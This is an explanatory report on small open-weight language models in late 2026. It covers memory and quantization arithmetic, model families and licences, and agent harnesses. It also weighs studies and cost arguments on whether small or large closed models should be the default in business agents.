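# Small open-weight language models in business and low-resource deployment: capability gaps, errors and control

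## What small open-weight models are and how they are run

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model builds a reply one token at a time by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the sequence and running the model again. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Qwen3.8 27B*, equates a window of 256,000 tokens with about 384 A4 pages.

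The predictions depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. A small model runs on a consumer device or a single workstation GPU (the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic), which in late 2026 means up to about 35 billion parameters. That limit is a convention. Artificial Analysis defines its "small" class as 4 to 40 billion, and some research papers stop at 10 billion. Among large models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 2.8 trillion, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs.

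### Open weights, open source and closed services

After training a model, the developer can publish the file of weights or keep it private. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. A closed model is available only as a service. Customers send text over the internet to the developer or a cloud partner, pay by the token, and get text back without receiving the weights.

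Companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open weights. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) puts the phrase in quotation marks. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, is typical. Its weights are free to use, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the training-data document. The exceptions come mostly from research groups, and Lambert lists the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Hugging Face's SmolLM among them.

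An organisation that only wants to use a model can run it, freeze it at one version and train it further with the weights alone. Without the training data, it cannot check what the model learned from, including whether the training text contained the answers to a published test.

Some models that anyone can download have licences that restrict business use. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let a company use, modify and sell the model, but some developers write their own terms. Lambert describes licences that require a separate agreement from companies above a revenue threshold, and notes that the terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma models let Google restrict use remotely. Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, would suit many low-resource settings, but its licence allows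 only non-commercial use, as Raschka (2026) notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model runs on a given machine depends first on whether its weights fit in memory. The arithmetic is short:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. A model with nine billion parameters then needs 9 × 16 ÷ 8 = 18 GB of memory, too much for most laptops. At 4 bits the same model needs 4.5 GB. The largest Gemma 4 model has 30.7 billion parameters and needs about 61 GB at 16 bits, so, as *Gemma 4* states, it fits on one 80 GB data-centre GPU. At 4 bits it needs about 15 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

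Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A common method divides the weights into small blocks, stores one scaling factor per block, and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 levels that 4 bits can represent. Rounding changes the weights slightly, which can change the model's output by an amount that depends on the method and the task.

Real files are larger than the formula's estimate because they also hold the scaling factors and usually keep some layers at higher precision. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 80 billion parameters, so the formula gives 40 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The copy Raschka ran took 48.2 GB of storage, or about 4.8 bits per parameter, and 51 GB of memory.

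The context needs memory as well. For every token it has read, a model keeps intermediate results (a "key" and a "value" in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) so that it need not compute them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

IBM's Granite 4.1 30B has 64 attention layers, each with 8 heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes a number. That comes to 262,144 bytes per token, the 256 KiB that Raschka lists. At the model's full window of 131,072 tokens, this key-value cache takes 34 GB, more than twice the 15 GB that the weights take at 4 bits.

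Newer designs reduce this memory use by using ordinary attention in only a few layers, while the others keep a fixed-size running state. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B uses ordinary attention in 16 of 64 layers and needs 64 KiB per token, or 8.6 GB for the same amount of text. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses it in six layers and needs 6 KiB per token, or 0.8 GB. Two models with nearly the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how long a document they can handle on the same machine.

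### Mixture-of-experts and looped models

A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The mid-sized Gemma 4 model has 128 experts per layer. Its router picks eight for each token, and a ninth expert processes every token. The model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token.

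Using only some of the experts for each token reduces computation but not memory use. All 25.2 billion parameters have to be kept in memory because the next token may go to other experts, which are not known until the router selects them.

A mixture-of-experts model runs faster than a dense model of similar total size. When one user runs a model locally, the slow step is usually moving weights from memory to the processor. A dense model has to move all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model moves only some of them. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab compares models with 16-bit weights at a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second. The dense Gemma 4 model has 61 GB of weights, so it cannot exceed 10 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts version moves about 7.6 GB per token, so its limit is about 80. Model names often include both the total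 and active parameter counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. Users can check the total to see whether a model fits in memory and use the active count to estimate roughly how fast it will run.

Some recent models instead save memory by using the same weights more than once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle twelve three times for every token, so it does the work of 48 layers with the memory of 24. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version without the loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation at run time to match it. Thinking Machines Lab found that extra passes improved results on long-context tests but did not change factual recall, since the number of facts a model can hold depends mostly on its total parameters.

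### The main families in late 2026

The table lists the small models in the families that businesses and researchers most often consider. The last column applies the formula above at exactly 4 bits, so real files will be somewhat larger.

| Family | Developer | Small models (total parameters) | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google | E2B (5.1B), E4B (8B), 12B, 26B-A4B, 31B | 2.6–15 GB |
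| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | 0.4–17.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 27B (both), 35B-A3B (3.6 only) | 13.5–17.5 GB |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | 3B and larger | from 1.5 GB |
| Granite 4 | IBM | 1B (version 4.0), 30B (version 4.1) | 0.5–15 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | about 20B | 10 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 31.6B, about 3B active | 16 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 29.6B | 15 GB |
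| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26.4B, 3.4B active | 13 GB |

The "E" in the names of the two smallest Gemma models stands for "effective". E2B stores 5.1 billion parameters but needs only about as much computation as a 2-billion-parameter model, because many of its parameters sit in lookup tables that need little arithmetic. Google built the two models for phones and single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi. In June it added the 12B model, which is aimed at laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that total downloads across all generations of Gemma had passed a billion by August.

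New small models appear every few weeks. Between mid-October and the end of November 2026, Raschka catalogued a 1.73-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI, the 3.9-billion Domyn Edge, a looped 4-billion model from NVIDIA and a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Nous Research had trained further. Inkling 2 Mini came out on 20 November. Its weights are mostly 4-bit from training onward, except for the last four layers, which are 8-bit, and the model takes up about 20 GB. Its developers ran it on a MacBook Pro in airplane mode, where it wrote a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. At the start of December, Ai2 published Olmicro, a set of small base models that Local Model Watch describes in *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026). A base model has only learned to continue text, so a deployer has to train it further before it will follow instructions reliably.

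### From a file of weights to an agent

Running one of these models can take little technical skill. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, a download page for quantized copies of Qwen3.8-27B, gives one command to install the free program llama.cpp and a second to download a 4-bit file and start a server on the user's own machine. The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's commercial service, so a program written for that service can often switch to the local model by changing little more than the server address.

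A model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a function. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop, using the results to choose the next step, until the task is done or something stops it. For example, in an agent that handles refunds for a shop, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the customer's message and a list of functions it may request, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The model outputs a request to look up order 4417. The harness checks the request's format, queries the database and adds the result to the context. The model then requests a refund of 30 euros, outputs a message requesting a photograph from the customer, or ends the conversation.

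When a small model uses tools, each result stays in the context, so a long task fills the KV cache, and a model that fitted in memory at the first step may not fit at the fiftieth. A malformed request, or a correctly formed one for the wrong order, also breaks the task in a way that a clumsy sentence in a chat would not. Developers now train models for tool use. Google lists native function calling and structured output among the features of Gemma 4, and IBM improved tool calling in Granite 4.1 through further training while keeping a conventional network design.

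### Size and openness are separate variables

A model's size and the openness of its weights vary independently, although much writing about "open models" is about very large ones and much writing about "small models" assumes that they are open. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 series includes an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which runs on a home graphics card once quantized, and another with 2.4 trillion, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). Openness can also change while size stays fixed. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a 594-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab launched as a closed service on 5 November, with plans to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. The word "Small" in its name is misleading, because the model needs about 300 GB of memory at 4 bits, more than any workstation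 GPU has.

Some small models are closed, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. OpenAI does not disclose their parameter counts, which makes them harder to compare with open models. Artificial Analysis groups open models by parameter count and closed ones by price, which is public. In Alibaba's tests, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beat GPT-5-mini on 58 of 74 benchmarks, according to the newsletter article *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Neither model was its developer's largest, so the result is weak evidence of how open and closed models compare at the frontier.

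The more common comparison is between a large closed model and a small open-weight one, which differ in both openness and size. Suppose a company replaces a closed frontier model with Qwen3.8-27B on its own server, and finds that its data now stays in the building but fewer tasks succeed. The data stays private because the model runs locally, while the failures are probably due more to the model's size, though differences in training could contribute. Testing a large open-weight model would help separate the effects of openness and size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The company could also run that model privately and lose far less capability, but the weights alone would take 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits, or eighteen GPUs with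 80 GB each.

Open weights allow a deployer to run the model itself, but it can also use a hosted service. Alibaba, for example, sells Qwen3.5-Flash, a hosted version of one of its open models with extra tools. Customers of that service send their data to Alibaba, just as customers of a closed OpenAI model send theirs to OpenAI.

### Three kinds of control

Sellers of open models mention control more than any other advantage. Google promises Gemma 4 users "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models", and IBM, which makes Granite, says in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* that open model families give developers more control over how they run and adapt AI. Control here includes at least three abilities, and a deployer can have one without the others.

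The case for open weights is strongest on control over deployment, which means deciding where the model runs and which version to use. A model file on the deployer's own disk stays the same until someone replaces it, and the model can run without a network connection.

Control over behaviour means deciding a model's tone, its refusals, the format of its tool calls and its skill at a particular job. Prompt instructions give some of this control with any model. Open weights also let deployers fine-tune the model on their own terms, by training it further on chosen examples or rewards. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* gives two examples from July 2026. Cisco trained IBM's Granite 4.0 1B into Antares, a model for security work at the command line. BTL-3 adapts Qwen3.6-27B for coding agents with an add-on file of under one gigabyte and leaves the original weights unchanged.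 Changing the weights can also have effects the deployer did not want, a risk that the phrase "complete control" leaves out.

Control over consequences means limiting what an agent's actions can affect. In the refund example, the shop can cap refunds at 50 euros, give the agent read-only access to customer records, or hold every payment until an employee approves it. These limits are set in the harness and in the permissions of the systems behind it. They work the same way for a small open model and a closed frontier model, and downloading a model's weights does not provide them.

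These distinctions separate three positions on which kind of model an organisation should build on. Advocates of small models hold that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, so it should use a small model by default and a large one only as an exception. Advocates of large closed models hold that mistakes over a long task cost more than a smaller model saves on tokens, so the default should be the most capable model available. Advocates of running one's own model want control over data, model version and continuity of service, an argument that applies equally to small and large open-weight models where the hardware allows.

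## The case for small models as the default in agents

Several later studies of small models in agents start from a June 2025 position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. In it, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, argue that an agent should use small models for most of its calls and a large one only where it needs general ability. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, fast enough to serve the person using it. In practice they mean models below about 10 billion parameters, a stricter limit than the 35 billion that counts as small in late 2026.

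### The argument and its premises

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models should do most of the work in agents. They reason that an agent uses a language model for a few specialised jobs, repeated with little variation, and that small models are already good enough at many of these jobs. Small models are also better suited to them, because a deployer can cheaply train one to produce exactly the output that the surrounding software expects, and they cost less to run. For an agent that also needs open conversation or hard reasoning, Belcak and colleagues recommend combining models of different sizes.

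Nearly all of these premises are empirical. Whether a small model is good enough depends on the model and the job, and benchmarks such as AgentFloor test this directly. The share of an agent's work that is narrow and repetitive varies between agents, and an operator can measure it by logging calls. Cost depends on how busy the hardware is. In *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, a talk published by the software company Arize, Belcak said small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper per token, provided the operator keeps the GPU fully used. Whether such savings should change how the industry builds agents is a judgement that nobody can measure, and Belcak and his co-authors call their position a value statement.

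The paper offers little new evidence for the empirical part of its argument. Belcak said in the same talk that it brings together existing observations and introduces no new benchmark or method. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it first appears. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, a blog version of the argument, uses the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2 to illustrate what small models can do, but compares it only with models of similar size. That comparison doesn't show whether it could replace a large model.

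The blog post also claims that a small model trained to answer in one format will not drift into another, because it has learned no other. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) provides a test of this, using an agent that decides for home-care agencies, one caregiver at a time, whether to offer someone a shift. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B produced malformed output in 23% of cases as released and in none after training on 11,621 recorded decisions. After the same training, the 4-billion-parameter version still produced malformed output in 12% of cases. Training can remove format errors, but how well it works depends on the model.

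### Why an agent's work divides into narrow calls

Belcak distinguishes two ways of building an agent. In one, the language model selects which tools to call and in what order. In the other, ordinary code runs a fixed process and calls the model only at set points, to classify a message, extract data or write a summary. Companies with well-established processes tend to use code to control much of the sequence of steps.

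Code can only use model output that it can parse, such as a label, a number or a list in a fixed format. Each place where the code calls the model therefore has its own prompt template and a limited set of valid answers. The same is true of tool calls when the model controls the workflow.

In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) studied a working open-source home-automation agent that makes five kinds of model call. When a user types "turn off the tv", one call sorts the request into one of four categories, and another receives a list of every device in the building and outputs the command. A request for a standing rule, such as switching on a light when a door opens, goes to a planning call and then to a call that writes Python code. The researchers tested nine models, without further training, on 280 cases. The table gives the percentage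 correct for three of them. Gemma 4 E4B has 8 billion parameters and is the best performer below the 10-billion limit, and Claude Sonnet 5 is a closed model from Anthropic.

| Call | Output | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request | one of 4 labels | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Sort questions about devices and automations | one of 10 labels | 96.4 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
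| Control devices | list of commands | 81.9 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | structured plan | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Write code | Python program | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

Code writing is the only task where the gap between Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 is too large to attribute to chance. The result for device control is less clear. The two models differed on five of the 116 cases, and Sonnet was right in all five, but two equally good models would produce a split this one-sided about 6% of the time. The case for small models is weaker under the stricter size limit that Belcak and colleagues use, because the 8-billion-parameter model keeps up on the two sorting tasks but falls well behind on the other three. Fine-tuning might narrow those gaps, but Kasnesis and colleagues did not try it.

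Their measurements also show that a narrow task can require a long prompt. The device-control prompt averages 28,122 tokens because it lists everything in the building, even though the correct output is often a single command.

### Mixed systems

A mixed system, which Belcak and colleagues call heterogeneous, uses small models for routine calls and a large model for the few hard ones. The simplest way to build one is to assign a model to each kind of call in advance. The home-automation software always selects the kind of call before making it, so the assignment is one line in a settings file. The alternative is a router that estimates the difficulty of each request as it arrives. A router can detect a hard case of a usually easy job, but it can also misjudge the difficulty.

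Kasnesis and colleagues tested the fixed assignment on a live installation, with a person judging whether each request had the right effect. With Claude Sonnet 5 handling every call, the agent succeeded on 39 of the 43 requests the software could support. With local models doing everything except planning and code writing, it again succeeded on 39, while spending 28% as much on Claude. With local models doing everything, it succeeded on 35. The test was small, with one rater and one building, but the results fit the argument for mixed systems.

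In another design, a larger model writes a program and a small model reads the data. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, had the larger model write the program without seeing the user's data. The program then ran on the user's device and called a small model there whenever it needed to interpret something, such as the text of an email. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps, models below 2 billion parameters solved no tasks when they ran the agent alone. As a helper to a program written by Qwen3.6-27B, a 2-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 45.8% to 61.3%. Qwen3.6-27B reached 81.0% when it ran the whole task and read the data itself, so keeping the data on the device lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. However, Qwen3.6-27B, which stood in for a cloud model here, would fit on a workstation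 GPU, and an organisation that owned one could have reached 81.0% without sending data to anyone.

### Moving an agent to small models, step by step

Belcak and colleagues describe a six-step procedure for converting an agent that uses a large model throughout. Suppose a wholesaler receives 2,000 invoices a month. Its agent sorts incoming mail, extracts the details of each invoice, matches the lines to purchase orders, writes to suppliers about errors and recommends how to handle disputed invoices. Commercial systems divide the work similarly. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists invoice capture, validation, duplicate detection and payment as separate functions.

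The wholesaler begins by logging every model call that is not part of a conversation with a person. Each log entry holds the prompt, the output and the contents of any tool call. For an extraction call, the entry includes the invoice text and a structured record with fields such as invoice number, date and total. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a call of this type, in which a fixed schema names the fields and the model leaves missing ones empty. Belcak and colleagues recommend encrypting the logs, restricting access and removing information about where each entry came from. Privacy rules can stop a project at this point. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), Shukla, Knowles and colleagues followed a similar procedure for NVIDIA's staff assistant and found that company policy restricted storing complete questions and answers.

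The next step is to clean the data. The rule of thumb is 10,000 to 100,000 examples per small model, so the wholesaler, with one extraction call per invoice, needs at least five months of logs. Easier jobs need fewer examples. Shukla and colleagues had 685, 60% of them for training, for a model that sends staff questions to one of seven specialist systems. The accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 14% to 96%, matching the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, although a better prompt alone had already raised accuracy to 86%.

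Cleaning also means removing personal and confidential details, which automated tools can mask or paraphrase. Invoices need extra care because the model must copy numbers exactly. If the wholesaler replaces a bank account number in the invoice text, it has to use the same invented number in the recorded output, or the examples will train the model to copy numbers incorrectly.

With clean logs, the wholesaler can use a clustering program to group similar calls. The groups would probably be sorting, extraction, line matching and supplier letters, with a mixed set of disputes left over. Clustering is unnecessary if the agent's code already has a separate prompt for each job. Some jobs may not need a language model at all, since a few lines of code can find two invoices with the same supplier and number.

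For each group, the wholesaler picks candidate models by their abilities, published test results, licence and memory needs. It should then test the candidates on its own logged invoices, because size does not reliably predict performance. In the home-automation tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 50.9% on device control, while the 2-billion-parameter version scored 62.1%.

The fifth step is to fine-tune each chosen model on the examples for its job, often by training it to imitate the large model's outputs. This also copies the large model's mistakes, so the wholesaler should correct the records wherever a clerk overruled the agent. Training had mixed results in Wang's home-care study. A professional scheduler reviewed the 77 cases where the trained model and the original disagreed, without knowing which model had made which decision, and sided with the trained model in 48.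 The trained model was more accurate overall, but it approved 27% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, against 20% for the original. The equivalent in accounts payable would be a model that handles more invoices correctly but also approves more of those a clerk would have stopped. The original model in Wang's study was GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, so the comparison does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model can replace a frontier one.

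Finally, the wholesaler repeats the cycle as suppliers change their layouts and new kinds of invoice arrive. Wang advises starting the cycle only once the agent's behaviour has settled. Early in that project, a one-line change to the prompt raised approvals from 2 to 40 out of 49 candidates. Retraining a model after every such change would have taken days or weeks.

The published steps do not include testing the new model against the old one before the switch. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing a new model to a small group of users first, with a way to switch back to the old one. The wholesaler could run both models for a month and have a clerk check every invoice where their outputs differ.

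Changing the harness can matter as much as training the model. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that processes budget requests, a task similar to invoice handling. Replacing Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemma 4 26B in the same harness cut accuracy from 97.3% to 75.0%. An automated optimiser then raised the small model's accuracy to 98.3% by giving it a detailed plan and fewer tools, and adding a check that blocks duplicate messages. Across seven business tasks and three small models, the new harnesses significantly improved performance in 16 of 21 combinations and closed the gap to the large model in seven. They helped most where the workflow stayed the same from case to case.

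### How many calls small models could take over

Belcak and colleagues estimate the share of replaceable calls in three open-source agents at about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with roles such as architect and engineer, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates computer programs through screenshots and simulated clicks.

These figures are judgements the authors made by listing what each agent uses a language model for and deciding which uses seem routine enough for a specialised small model. In MetaGPT, they count boilerplate code and template-based documents as routine and leave system design and debugging to a large model. They did not log any calls or run a small model in any of the three agents. The percentages are also shares of calls, so an agent that handles 60% of its calls with small models can still fail most of its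 tasks if the errors fall on steps that the rest of the task depends on.

Press coverage has made the estimates sound firmer and higher. PPC Land's *NVIDIA Research challenges 57 billion AI infrastructure strategy with small language models* reported that small models can handle 60–80% of agent tasks. That range does not match the three estimates, which refer to calls rather than tasks.

### Objections and correspondence

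Belcak and colleagues most often meet the objection that a large model will always handle language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that small models can use designs suited to their size, and deployers can fine-tune them or let them reason for longer. They also argue that agents break problems into parts so simple that a broader understanding adds little.

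How well a small model works as the default depends a lot on who breaks the task into steps. In the invoice agent, engineers have already done this in code. When the model has to plan for itself, planning becomes one of the harder calls to the model, and tests by Kasnesis and colleagues and by Radovič and colleagues show the smallest models failing at it.

The paper's summary calls small models "necessarily more economical", which overstates its position on cost. The paper acknowledges that a central provider can keep its hardware busier and that running one's own servers takes skilled staff. It describes the economics as highly case-specific and the question as still open.

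They attribute the slow adoption of small models to past investment in central infrastructure, benchmarks that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity. Wang gives a more technical reason. Five small models failed the home-care task as released, while a larger model worked with little prompting, so most engineers will choose the larger one.

The authors invited critiques and promised to publish all correspondence. By January 2026, NVIDIA had published one letter and a notice about a backlog. In the letter, a friendly one from July 2025, Alexei Novikov writes that some people now see large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an alternative to agents built from many small steps. He suggests that the paper address this. Belcak agrees that some people overrate reasoning, and replies that the authors treated it as something small models can also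 use within specialised tasks. He does not respond to Novikov's other point, that many banks cannot send personal data to outside services.

NVIDIA has commercial interests on both sides of the argument. It sells the hardware on which small models run, and its blog post recommends its own Nemotron models and NeMo software for the conversion. But it also sells the hardware for large models. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If customers replaced large models with small ones, they might need fewer data-centre chips, unless cheaper calls led them to run many more agents. The paper states that its views are the authors' own. NVIDIA has also supported some of the later evidence. Shukla and colleagues work there, and Kasnesis and colleagues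 ran their local models on hardware from an NVIDIA grant.

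## The case for large closed models as the default

For the first three years of generative AI, companies chose the best frontier model, sent it every prompt and paid for the access, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Gillin thinks rising costs are now ending that practice, but it still has many followers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, in which over a third preferred closed models, a share that had grown since March 2024. The sample was not random, and all three writers work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 110 of 162 enterprises said their main platform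 for building agents came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Some people who publicly defend this choice also profit from it. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, and Lydia Hallie, who works on it, are employees of Anthropic, which charges more per token for its larger models. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the software company Smartsheet, is a buyer and would save money if cheaper models were good enough. Smartsheet mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon and still favours frontier models, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). The company is also exploring open-weight models as a hedge against price changes and may send them simple tasks later.

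### Requests that nobody foresaw

An agent that handles refunds has a narrow job, but customers bring it many different problems. One might want to return a gift that someone else bought, partly with a voucher, from an account that no longer exists. Each such problem is rare, but together they can be a noticeable share of the work. For example, if a shop's customers raise 500 unusual problems, each about once in 10,000 messages, these make up 5% of all messages. If the shop trains a small model on 10,000 logged messages, each problem has a 37% chance of not appearing in the log, so about 180 of the 500 will be missing from the training data. Most of the others will appear only once or twice.

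In those cases the model has to rely on general ability, and larger models have more of it. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, writes that larger models handle ambiguity better, while smaller ones do best with specific instructions and can be confidently wrong however much context they get. According to InfoQ (2026), Cherny used Opus 4.5 for all his coding because its better tool use made it faster overall, although it was slower than the smaller Sonnet. Both comparisons are between closed Anthropic models, so they support choosing large models over small ones but not closed models over open ones.

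In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, found that the large open-weight model Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected. They still prefer Fable for daily work, in part because they think Anthropic has built better products around its model. They also consider public benchmarks a poor proxy for real work, because developers can train on tasks that closely mimic them. The products around a model are part of its harness, which a deployer can change without changing the model.

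The AI company Hebbia has evidence for the reply that fine-tuning can make up for a model's small size. Hebbia's *The Hidden Economics of LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which the company trained to pick exact passages out of documents, matched the best frontier models at about one forty-third of the size. Dheeraj Pandey, whose company DevRev sells a customer support platform, told Gillin that open-weight models came close to frontier models on DevRev's own benchmark of business tasks. Neither result shows how the models handle cases missing from the training data or the benchmark.

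The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends a mixed system, but such a system covers those cases only if it detects that they are hard, and an unforeseen case may look routine. One alternative is to send each request to the large model first. Willison (2026) passes on a tip from the programmer Jesse Vincent, who lets Fable decide which smaller tasks to hand to other models. This costs more because the large model has to read every request.

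To settle the argument for a particular job, a firm would need a random sample of its real requests, including rare ones. It could then count errors separately for common and rare requests, and check how often the small model passed on the requests it could not handle.

### How a shared service keeps its hardware busy

A GPU that serves a single user spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. Goedecke explains in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally* that a server can instead stack tokens from many users' requests into one table and multiply them all by the weights at once, so it reads the weights only once for the whole group, called a batch.

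The dense Gemma 4 model generates 10 tokens per second for one user at a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second. With ten users in the batch, each pass through the weights produces one token for each user. Each user still gets about 10 tokens per second, so the machine produces about 100 in total while reading a tenth as much weight data per token.

This saving has a limit, because the arithmetic grows with the batch and eventually takes longer than the reading. Reiner Pope, who runs the AI chip company MatX, works out where that happens in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. A pass needs (batch size × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed) for the multiplication and (total parameters ÷ memory speed) for reading the weights. Setting the two equal gives

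batch size ≈ 300 × total parameters ÷ active parameters

where 300 is roughly the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed on most GPUs. A dense model therefore needs about 300 simultaneous requests to use the hardware fully, and a mixture-of-experts model needs more. For a DeepSeek model, Pope takes the ratio of total to active parameters as 8 and arrives at more than 2,000 requests, or about 128,000 tokens per second. The parameter counts Pope quotes, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, would put the batch nearer 5,700. Without batching, Pope says, the cost per token can be a thousand times higher.

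The formula leaves out the KV cache, which is different for every request and so can't be shared across a batch. At Qwen3.6-27B's 64 KiB per token, a batch of 300 requests of 8,000 tokens each would need 157 GB for the cache alone, far more memory than a workstation GPU has.

To fill a batch, a server needs separate requests that arrive at about the same time, because each token in a single conversation depends on the one before. Chat services typically wait 5 to 10 milliseconds to collect these requests, according to Goedecke. A busy provider receives plenty in that time, but a private server in a small firm may receive only one.

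The private server also sits idle between requests. If the wholesaler with 2,000 invoices a month needed 30 seconds of computing for each, its server would work for about 17 of the month's 730 hours. Each token would then cost more than forty times as much as on the same server in constant use. That would cancel the 10- to 30-fold saving that Belcak claims for small models, which depends on the GPU being fully used. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the private server, because a provider's hardware is not always fully used either and the provider's price includes a profit. It also doesn't apply if the model runs on a computer that the wholesaler already owns for other work.

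Belcak and colleagues leave the question of cost open in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, but they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. A stronger reply is that the cost argument favours shared services, which can run open models too. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one such service, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

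Large providers may also gain an advantage by fitting models, software and chips to one another. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that many twofold gains can multiply into a hundredfold gain. One of his examples, though, is DeepSeek, which designed its open-weight model for a particular NVIDIA chip.

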